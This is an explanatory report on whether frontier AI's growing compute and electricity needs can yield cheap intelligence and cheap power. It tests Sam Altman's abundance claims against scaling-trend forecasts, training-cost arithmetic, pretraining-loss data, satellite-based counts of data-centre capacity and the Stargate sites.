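# The compute and energy that advanced AI needs, and whether cheap intelligence and cheap power will follow

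## The promise of cheap intelligence and energy, and the units used to test it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips in data centres. Making and using a model both take *compute*, meaning the calculation itself and the hardware capacity to do it, and compute takes electricity. A *frontier model*, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, now needs enough compute and electricity to matter to power grids and lenders. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, compared the planned power consumption of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with that of New York City and San Diego together. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a single 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). A *gigawatt* (GW) is a rate of power use, about the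 output of one large nuclear reactor.

Some of the people behind this construction expect it to produce abundance. The best-known statement of that view is *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He argued that the two had long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both (and "good governance") people could in theory have anything else. He also wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within grasp, borrowing a phrase from the early years of nuclear power.

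The essay briefly describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI does work that people will pay for, and the income funds more data centres, which run more capable systems that earn more. In the second, which is physical, manufacturers build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so produce more robots, chip factories and data centres. "As datacenter production gets automated", Altman wrote, the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity. He seems to mean that robots would replace human labour at every stage of construction until power is the only large expense left. Automation alone would not lower the cost that far, because builders would still have to pay for land, ore and the use of the robots, and a chip maker with few rivals can charge much more than its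 chips cost to make.

Altman mentioned the governance condition in brackets in one place and explained it in another. He said developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. They must then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting it concentrate in any one person, company or country. Superintelligence could become cheap to produce without being widely shared, which would fulfil only half of Altman's promise.

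Three months later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, posted on 23 September 2025, Altman set the goal of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, or 52 GW a year. Altman expected this to take years and to need new ideas at every level, "from chips to power to building to robotics". OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper from the same month, put the total generating capacity of the United States at 1,251 GW, so each year's output of the factory could draw about 4% of that. The same paper reported that China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024, more than eight gigawatts a week. A country can evidently build power stations at that pace, but it is less clear whether one industry can fill data centres at an eighth of it. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), from April, announced that the company had already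 passed its target of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. That is a little under a quarter of a gigawatt a week, and it counts capacity that OpenAI had secured, much of which had not yet been built.

Altman's wording has varied since. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the industry was "about to deliver" on intelligence too cheap to meter. By March 2026, he was calling that an old energy-industry phrase "that didn't quite work" and describing a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water, according to Rev's transcript of a talk to investors, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. In a podcast interview that October, he said self-replicating data centres were "within grasp", according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*. When the interviewer objected that permits and parts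 were the real obstacle, Altman answered that robots could make more of the parts, which would end the compute shortage "over a long period of time".

In a talk at Stanford in June 2026, summarised by the Chinese journalist Li Jia (李佳), Altman compared AI with energy, saying that people use more of it when the price falls tenfold. Economists call this a *rebound effect*, a rise in use that offsets some or all of the saving from greater efficiency or a lower price. Altman expected the shortage of compute to last, in some sense, for as long as AI kept improving. This does not contradict the original promise outright, since electricity is both cheap and metered. But "abundant" then describes the price of a unit, while total spending and power use, in gigawatts, may keep rising.

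### Four propositions

Altman's forecast is really several claims, and they can fail separately:

1. Frontier AI needs exponentially more compute and power.
2. The cost of AI will fall towards the cost of electricity.
3. Energy will become plentiful and cheap.
4. The resulting growth will repay the investment.

In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, written evidence to a United States Senate committee, Altman (2025) argues that AI needs exponentially more resources to keep improving. He says a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, or *I* ≈ *k* log *R*. Each equal step in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources needed by a fixed factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand. Steady progress by this route requires exponential growth in inputs, unless researchers learn to get more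 out of each chip. Altman justifies the expense by claiming that the economic value of each equal step is "super-exponential". The logarithm rests on published scaling laws, which relate a model's measured performance to its resources. The testimony contains no data for the claim about value, though investors rely on it just as heavily. Forecasters can extend past trends in compute to see where they lead. Analysts can then check what has been built by counting buildings and cooling units in satellite images and construction permits, but these counts reveal little about what the chips inside are doing.

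Altman testified that the price of using *a given level* of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The newest ability can stay expensive even as last year's gets very cheap, and buyers may prefer the newest. OpenAI spent about $10 million of compute on a single proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and several hundred million dollars on mathematics research altogether, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argued in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight. Engineers can estimate what it costs to supply AI, and so test how near that cost could come to the price of power. Price lists show what customers pay, which may be more than the cost of supply, or less if a company is charging less to gain market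 share.

Cheap AI depends directly on cheap power. At the May 2025 hearing, Altman said that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy" and that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. If he is right, AI will get more expensive when electricity does. *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025) quotes his remark to criticise it. Five months after the hearing, the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* described energy as "the binding constraint to chip-building". When BlackRock's interviewer asked about the demand for power, Altman was optimistic "in the long term" and, for the meantime, was "hoping for a miracle" in how much work models do per watt. He had some grounds for hope, since he estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly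 16 months. The evidence here comes from grid operators' records, which are solid but cover only the past, and from electricity forecasts, which depend on how many of the announced data centres open.

The fourth proposition is hard to reconcile with the second. If the price of AI falls to the cost of the electricity, sellers will have nothing left to pay for the chips and buildings they have already bought. A data centre built by robots might leave little to repay, but those under construction now are expensive. Very large sales could solve the problem. In a July 2026 interview, which Long Yue (龙玥) reported in Chinese, Altman reckoned that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would be enough to pay for training. Company accounts show how far off that is. Those of the *hyperscalers*, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that run very large cloud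 data centres, include both *capital expenditure* (capex, the money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) and *operating cash flow* (the cash a business brings in before it pays for investment). Loan contracts determine who loses money if the revenue does not come. Historians can compare this boom with earlier ones, and economists can model growth, though their results depend heavily on what they assume AI will be able to do.

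Critics dispute different claims, and someone who rejects one may accept the rest. Gizmodo, in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, blamed the industry for soaring electricity costs and noted that OpenAI had just dropped a planned expansion in Texas because of trouble with the financing. It added that Friar had once expected a federal *backstop*, a promise by a stronger party to cover part of a lender's loss, but later withdrew the suggestion. Luccioni objected to the premise that AI must keep getting bigger. Others doubt that customers will want this much AI. OpenAI shared that doubt for a while. Altman told the July interviewer that in early 2025 the company feared its revenue would not keep up with its purchases of compute, and that it branched out into consumer and media products partly to keep the chips in use. He now finds that worry absurd, because revenue across the industry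 has grown faster than expected.

Some economists accept the predicted demand but doubt that AI will add much to economic growth. They expect only a small rise in *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and the usual measure of technical progress. Others accept nearly everything claimed about the technology but think offices and firms will change slowly. Altman has come to agree with them in part. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023 he expected a rapid upheaval in the software industry, but by August 2026, according to Huxiu, he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. Slow change may be the most serious of these concerns for lenders, because a loan due in 2031 needs revenue by then.

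### From FLOP to megawatts and dollars

Testing any of this requires a way of getting from calculation to electricity and money. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and AI researchers give the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP as an example. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they reach 40% of that. If the developer wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then:

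chips = 10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000

Developers now use newer chips as well, so analysts convert all chips to *H100-equivalents*. A chip with three times the computing capacity of an H100 counts as three.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, provides a real-world example of power use. Its head, Michael Intrator, told the May 2025 hearing that it ran more than 250,000 chips on 360 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt), according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An H100 on its own draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to other processors, memory, networking, cooling and losses. At CoreWeave's rate, 290,000 chips need about 420 megawatts.

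Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, the network and the building. The developer then needs about $11.6 billion of capex before the run can start. The chips will do other work for years afterwards, so only part of that should be charged to this run. The yearly charge can be worked out with a *capital recovery factor*, the share of an asset's price that must be recovered each year to repay it with a return over its life. For a return *r* over *n* years, the factor is *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ). At 10% over five years it is 0.264, which makes about $3.1 billion a year, or $840 million for the 100 days. The electricity, at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, costs about $60 million. These are round numbers for illustration, and a proper cost model is needed to estimate the actual gap between hardware and electricity costs.

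*Power and energy* are easy to confuse. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in megawatts or gigawatts. Energy is the total used over time, and for data centres analysts usually count it in terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt load running all year uses 8.76 TWh, and the example run uses about 1 TWh. To finish that run in 50 days, the developer would need twice as many chips and twice the power, but the same amount of energy. Grid planners mostly worry about power, while the electricity bill depends heavily on energy.

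Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second, but he did not explain how OpenAI arrived at the figure. At a billion queries a day, that would be a steady 14 megawatts, or about 0.14% of the power of a 10-gigawatt campus. The figure dates from mid-2025 and describes a typical exchange with a chatbot. Training is a separate load, and so are AI agents that work on a task for hours. By July 2026, according to Friar, agents accounted for 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's own staff generated with its models.

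A second distinction is between *IT power*, which runs the computing equipment, and *facility power*, which also includes cooling, conversion losses and the rest of the site. If a site needs 25% on top of its IT power, 1 GW of facility power leaves 800 MW for computing. Companies often announce gigawatt figures without saying which they mean, and Intrator did not say either.

*Training* builds a model, and *inference* runs the finished model to answer requests. As Altman explained to the BlackRock audience, training uses a huge number of chips to process data for weeks or months, and the resulting model is a file of numbers. The company pays for training before the model has any customers, and that cost doesn't depend on how many customers it gets, whereas the cost of inference grows with use. In August 2025, most of what OpenAI was building was for inference. Altman told reporters that month,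 "We're profitable on inference", and added that without the cost of training OpenAI would be "a very profitable company" (Willison 2025).

Companies measure and sell inference by the *token*, a small piece of text. Huxiu reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task for its next generation of models instead. Its customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if it cost them more, because they wanted a price they could check.

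## Trend forecasts: the compute and power a frontier model may need by 2030

The example run of 10²⁷ FLOP needed about 420 megawatts. Forecasters mostly estimate what the largest run will draw in 2030 by extending past trends. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a detailed forecast of this kind by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They expect the peak facility power of the largest run to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year, from around 100 megawatts in early 2025 to between 4 and 16 gigawatts in 2030.

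### How compute growth becomes power growth

The compute in a run equals the power of the cluster, times the operations it performs per unit of energy, times the length of the run. Power is therefore compute divided by the other two, and the same division works for yearly growth:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

In recent years, training compute has grown by a factor of roughly 4 a year, energy efficiency by roughly 1.4 and training duration by roughly 1.26. At those rates, power grows 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.27 times a year, close to the 2.2 times that the forecasters found by looking directly at the power of training clusters.

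Training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The forecasters assume that it will keep growing at this rate until 2030. xAI used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. That was 20 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, released two years earlier, but the power of the training cluster rose only about sevenfold, from 22 to 150 megawatts.

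*Hardware efficiency*, the work a chip does per watt, improved by 26% a year across a set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and has improved by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The low estimate is the average of the two, 33%. The high estimate adds the gain from switching from the 16-bit number format most developers had used for training to an 8-bit format, which could in theory double efficiency. A doubling over five years adds about 15% a year, which raises the estimate from 33% to roughly 52%.

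The *duration* of training runs has grown by 26% a year among notable models and by about 50% a year among frontier models. By 2025 many runs lasted around 100 days. Neither rate can continue for long, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a run of more than about 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day. Competition also pushes developers to release new models every few months. The forecasters therefore assumed growth of only 10% to 20% a year.

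Putting these rates into the formula, with compute growth fixed at 4.2, gives the following:

| Case | Efficiency growth | Duration growth | Power growth per year | Largest run after 4.75 years, from 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.52 | 1.20 | 2.3 | 5 GW |
| Middle | 1.42 | 1.15 | 2.6 | 9 GW |
| Fast | 1.33 | 1.10 | 2.9 | 15 GW |

EPRI and Epoch let compute growth vary too. They drew many random combinations of the three rates and reported the middle 80% of the results, which gave the range of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The high yearly rate is only about a third above the low one, but the difference compounds, so the high figure for 2030 is almost four times the low one. Counting five full years of growth, instead of four and three-quarters, would raise the 2030 range to about 5 to 21 GW.

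Most of the forecast lies above the historical trend because the forecasters expect run lengths to grow more slowly. This is the forecast's weakest step, since a developer that cannot extend a run might build a bigger cluster, as the formula implies, or might settle for less compute. Efficiency is similarly uncertain, because a company with better chips may use them to do more computing on the same power. The forecasters acknowledge both problems and offer the historical rate of 2.2 as a more cautious alternative.

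They did not assess whether anyone could supply this much power. Epoch AI had concluded in an earlier study that compute could grow fourfold a year through 2030, with the largest run needing more than 5 GW, but it is much less sure about the upper end of the new range. Money may run short before power does. The Memphis cluster where xAI trained Grok 3 cost an estimated $7 billion, and the cost of training has been growing about 2.4 times a year. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring the cost of a single cluster above $500 billion.

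A trend line cannot show when the trend will end. The confidence intervals come from the scatter of past models around the line, so they leave out the chance that lenders become unwilling to wait for returns or that bigger models stop being worth the expense. According to the EPRI paper, fourfold growth must slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s", though exactly when is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025, so the trend has also become harder to check against new models.

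### Bolder forecasts and the record so far

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a better-known forecast in June 2024, in an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years, or about 3.2 times a year, until it cost a trillion dollars:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 100 MW |
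| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The 2024 row was accurate. That year xAI began using its Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which had a peak power of about 150 megawatts. The 2026 row looks about right for size. According to Epoch AI, xAI planned to expand its second Memphis site to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents this year. StockAlarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put its AI capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in an August filing. But Aschenbrenner was writing about training clusters, and a company's total capacity also serves customers and other research, so these figures do not show that anyone has used a full gigawatt for one training run.

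His spending forecast was, if anything, too low. He thought total AI investment might pass a trillion dollars a year by 2027, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that it was already approaching that rate.

His last row is much harder to believe. A 100 GW cluster would use about as much power as the 2025 forecast gave for all the AI in the world in 2030. His power figure is so high partly because his numbers work out at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every year, with no allowance for more efficient chips. If efficiency improves by 33% a year from 2024, 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 GW in 2030, not far above the top of Epoch and EPRI's range.

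More recent forecasts of the total are higher than theirs. In 2025 EPRI and Epoch started from about 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide and applied growth of 64% to 70% a year, which gives 120 to 140 GW in 2030. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave much larger numbers on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 25 August 2026. He expected the industry to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029, according to StockAlarm. That adds up to at least 240 GW in four years. He put total investment from 2024 to 2029 at about $11 trillion, with $6 trillion from cash and $5 trillion from credit.

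These are an analyst's estimates, but Patel tracks orders for chips and equipment, which are firmer evidence than a trend line because companies have committed to them. Orders are probably a good guide for the next year or two, but the figures for 2028 and 2029 depend on customers and lenders who have not yet agreed to anything. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected the tightest limit by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. He did not think power in the United States would be a problem. If he is right, Epoch and EPRI's forecast is missing chip supply as much as electricity supply.

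### How the compute is divided

The largest training run uses only part of one company's compute, and the leading AI companies use only part of the world's. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Installation takes months, so 12 to 16 million were probably running, which puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its DeepMind laboratory probably used a little under half of that, and the rest went to cloud customers and services such as recommendations. The five developers with the most compute, including Google's and Meta's laboratories, probably had less than half of the total. Epoch calls these estimates tentative, and the figures for Google and Meta are the least certain.

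Epoch AI estimated that the industry's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. The experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before they commit to a large one. This earlier work is part of what makes a final training run expensive. In August 2025 OpenAI was building mostly for inference, but a year later Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the labs were shifting compute from inference to research and development.

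Developers have an economic reason to keep using compute for both training and inference. More training can produce a model that needs less compute to give an equally good answer, so a company with many users gains more from it. In a simplified model of this trade-off, cited by EPRI, Epoch researchers found that a developer should spend about equally on both. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, use more compute for inference, but they also need additional training, which gives better results at larger scale.

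OpenAI's figures fit the forecast reasonably well. The power of its data centres rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips are more efficient. At the forecast's middle rate, the largest training run would have needed about 0.26 GW in early 2026, or 14% of what OpenAI had. But if that share stayed the same in 2030, a company using 9 GW for a training run would have more than 60 GW in total, nearly half of the 120 to 140 GW the forecasters expected worldwide.

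A company's compute can grow faster than the industry's only until the company has taken its rivals' share. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. To sustain fourfold annual growth, total investment would have to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. If it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The fourth proposition, that growth will repay the investment, would then have to come true soon enough for the first to continue to hold.

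Slower growth in compute would not stop AI from improving. Even with flat spending, companies would still add chips each year, and each generation of chips would be better than the last. Companies could also keep looking for better methods.

### One run across many sites

A large training run can draw its power from several places. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI sketched a plan for a 10 GW run split across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 830 MW on average, which is far easier to find than 10 GW in one place.

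In the simplest version, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated, average them, and update their copies to match. Distance is a small problem, because light takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through fibre. The volume of data is a bigger problem, and the sites need very large fibre connections to carry it. Suppose the model has 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, and each change takes 16 bits. One full set of changes is then 80 trillion bits, which takes about 0.8 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 trillion bits a second. A few such transfers per step are tolerable if a step lasts ten seconds or more, and engineers can overlap some of the exchange with the calculation.

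Google has already spread training across sites on a smaller scale. It trained its Gemini models in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. Developers still plan huge single campuses, such as the 10 GW site that OpenAI leased in August, probably because good sites remain and one campus is simpler to run. Spreading out a run makes local grid connections easier, but the developer still has to buy all the chips.

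### Better algorithms and a sudden improvement

Better methods let researchers get the same results from less compute each year, which weakens the case for ever larger training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Even so, the paper found that increases in compute had contributed more to the progress of language models than better methods had.

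Greater efficiency has not reduced total demand for compute so far. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for training models with about a tenth of the compute of comparable American ones. Every large American cloud company then announced big increases in AI investment for the year. A company that needs a third of the compute to match last year's model can save the money, or spend the same and get a much better model. The leading developers have consistently chosen the better model, because last year's ability soon becomes cheap everywhere. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms improved faster than the supply of chips grew.

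*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little in small models and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers who discover methods like this have a reason to want more compute.

It also makes progress hard to measure with small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.9 a year, well short of threefold. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, 40 million times less than Grok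 3, so they would have missed gains that appear only at scale.

In November 2026 OpenAI released unusually direct evidence of progress inside a leading company. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published its record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To compute the loss, researchers take text the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each correct next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and has to predict the last. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*, the loss is:

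*L* = −(1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of ln *p*

A lower loss means better predictions. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

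*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

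In the usual scaling law, loss approaches a floor as compute grows: *L* = *L*₀ + *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, and the other letters are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly fall should get smaller rather than larger. For the fall to speed up this much, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before or found much better methods or data, unless the measurement is wrong.

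gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The record supports this in one respect. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's record fits as well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published that company's loss curve in December, and METR found a less distinct acceleration in it, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Catching up probably explains a good part of OpenAI's jump, though it does not tell us how fast the loss will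 fall from here. The OpenAI test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

The long flat stretch is also a problem for the 2025 forecast. The compute trend follows whichever companies have the largest runs, so it can keep rising while one of the leading developers makes little progress in pretraining. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of AI capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that, among reasoning models anyone can download,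 capability rose about half as fast at a fixed pretraining loss as it did at the frontier. The capability indices show no break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss.

OpenAI plotted its models' losses against dates. Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training FLOP, which would also be more useful for forecasting power. If the recent gains came mainly from larger runs, they support the forecast of several gigawatts by 2030. If they came mainly from better methods, a developer could have achieved them with little extra power, and the size of its next run would depend on how much each additional gigawatt could improve the model.

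## Satellite images and permits: how much has been built

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because their chips turn electricity into heat, which most sites remove with rows of big fans on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI finds these sites in satellite images and counts the equipment for its public database, *AI data centers*. When the database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%. By late November 2026 it covered 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

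### From fans to megawatts

The researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports and local permits, then look for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has heavy cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

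Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they get from fans to power. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. *Peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is a site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Unless they have better information, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to run efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else.

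One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model estimates its cooling at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers usually count three gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, or about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the permit implies 212 MW.

If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, the researchers can multiply that number by the server power per chip and add 14% for other computing equipment. They trust this method more but can rarely use it. Air-quality permits are easier to get. Builders must list their diesel backup generators in these permits because the generators pollute, and the generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. This check is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup than they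 would need to run at full power.

The cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it. Its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, though the team had used some of those values to tune it. The team expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Some of these errors should cancel when 99 sites are added together, but an error from a wrong assumption about PUE would not.

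Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes larger errors. The team at first treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Sites under 100 MW are easy to miss. Even a perfect count of the fans would not show who is using the chips or for what.

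### Thirty gigawatts of chips

Epoch AI estimated the world total from chip sales, which doesn't require finding any buildings. It used financial reports to work out how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold. It then multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated maximum power, and multiplied the result by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and losses. This gave about 30 GW of facility power at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips alone account for about 12 GW, which probably explains why *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) gave a lower figure of over 10 GW for the hardware in the same database.

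The multiplier comes from a data centre full of one recent type of Nvidia server. For chips from other makers at individual sites, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74, based on the same server's specifications, to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 or 1.2 gives an overall factor of 2.4 or 2.1. If 2.1 held for every chip, the total would be nearer 25 GW.

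The 30 GW also includes chips that had not yet been installed. Probably only about 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running by then. If power divides in the same proportion, the working capacity was 18 to 24 GW, slightly more than the roughly 17 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI's 2025 forecast implied. These figures all measure capacity rather than electricity used. Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

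The two methods can be combined to estimate the worldwide total. Epoch AI estimates that the tracked sites held 46% of the world's working AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing the sites' 20.4 GW by 46% suggests about 44 GW worldwide, and the interval gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. But the percentage comes from dividing the compute at the tracked sites by chip sales, so an error in the sales figures would affect both methods.

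### Stargate

Stargate is a $500 billion project of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined the project's seven American sites in April 2026 and found activity at all of them. Epoch AI expected the sites to exceed 9 GW of facility power by 2029, enough for about 20 million H100-equivalents, or as much AI compute as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

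| Site | Planned facility power | Power source | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and the grid, including local wind | 0.3 GW operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Roof going onto the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Two on-site gas systems | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new generation and storage built by SB Energy | Frame and roof of the first building |
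| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% from solar, wind and batteries | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | The utility DTE Energy, with batteries | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 GW | Probably the grid | Some land cleared |

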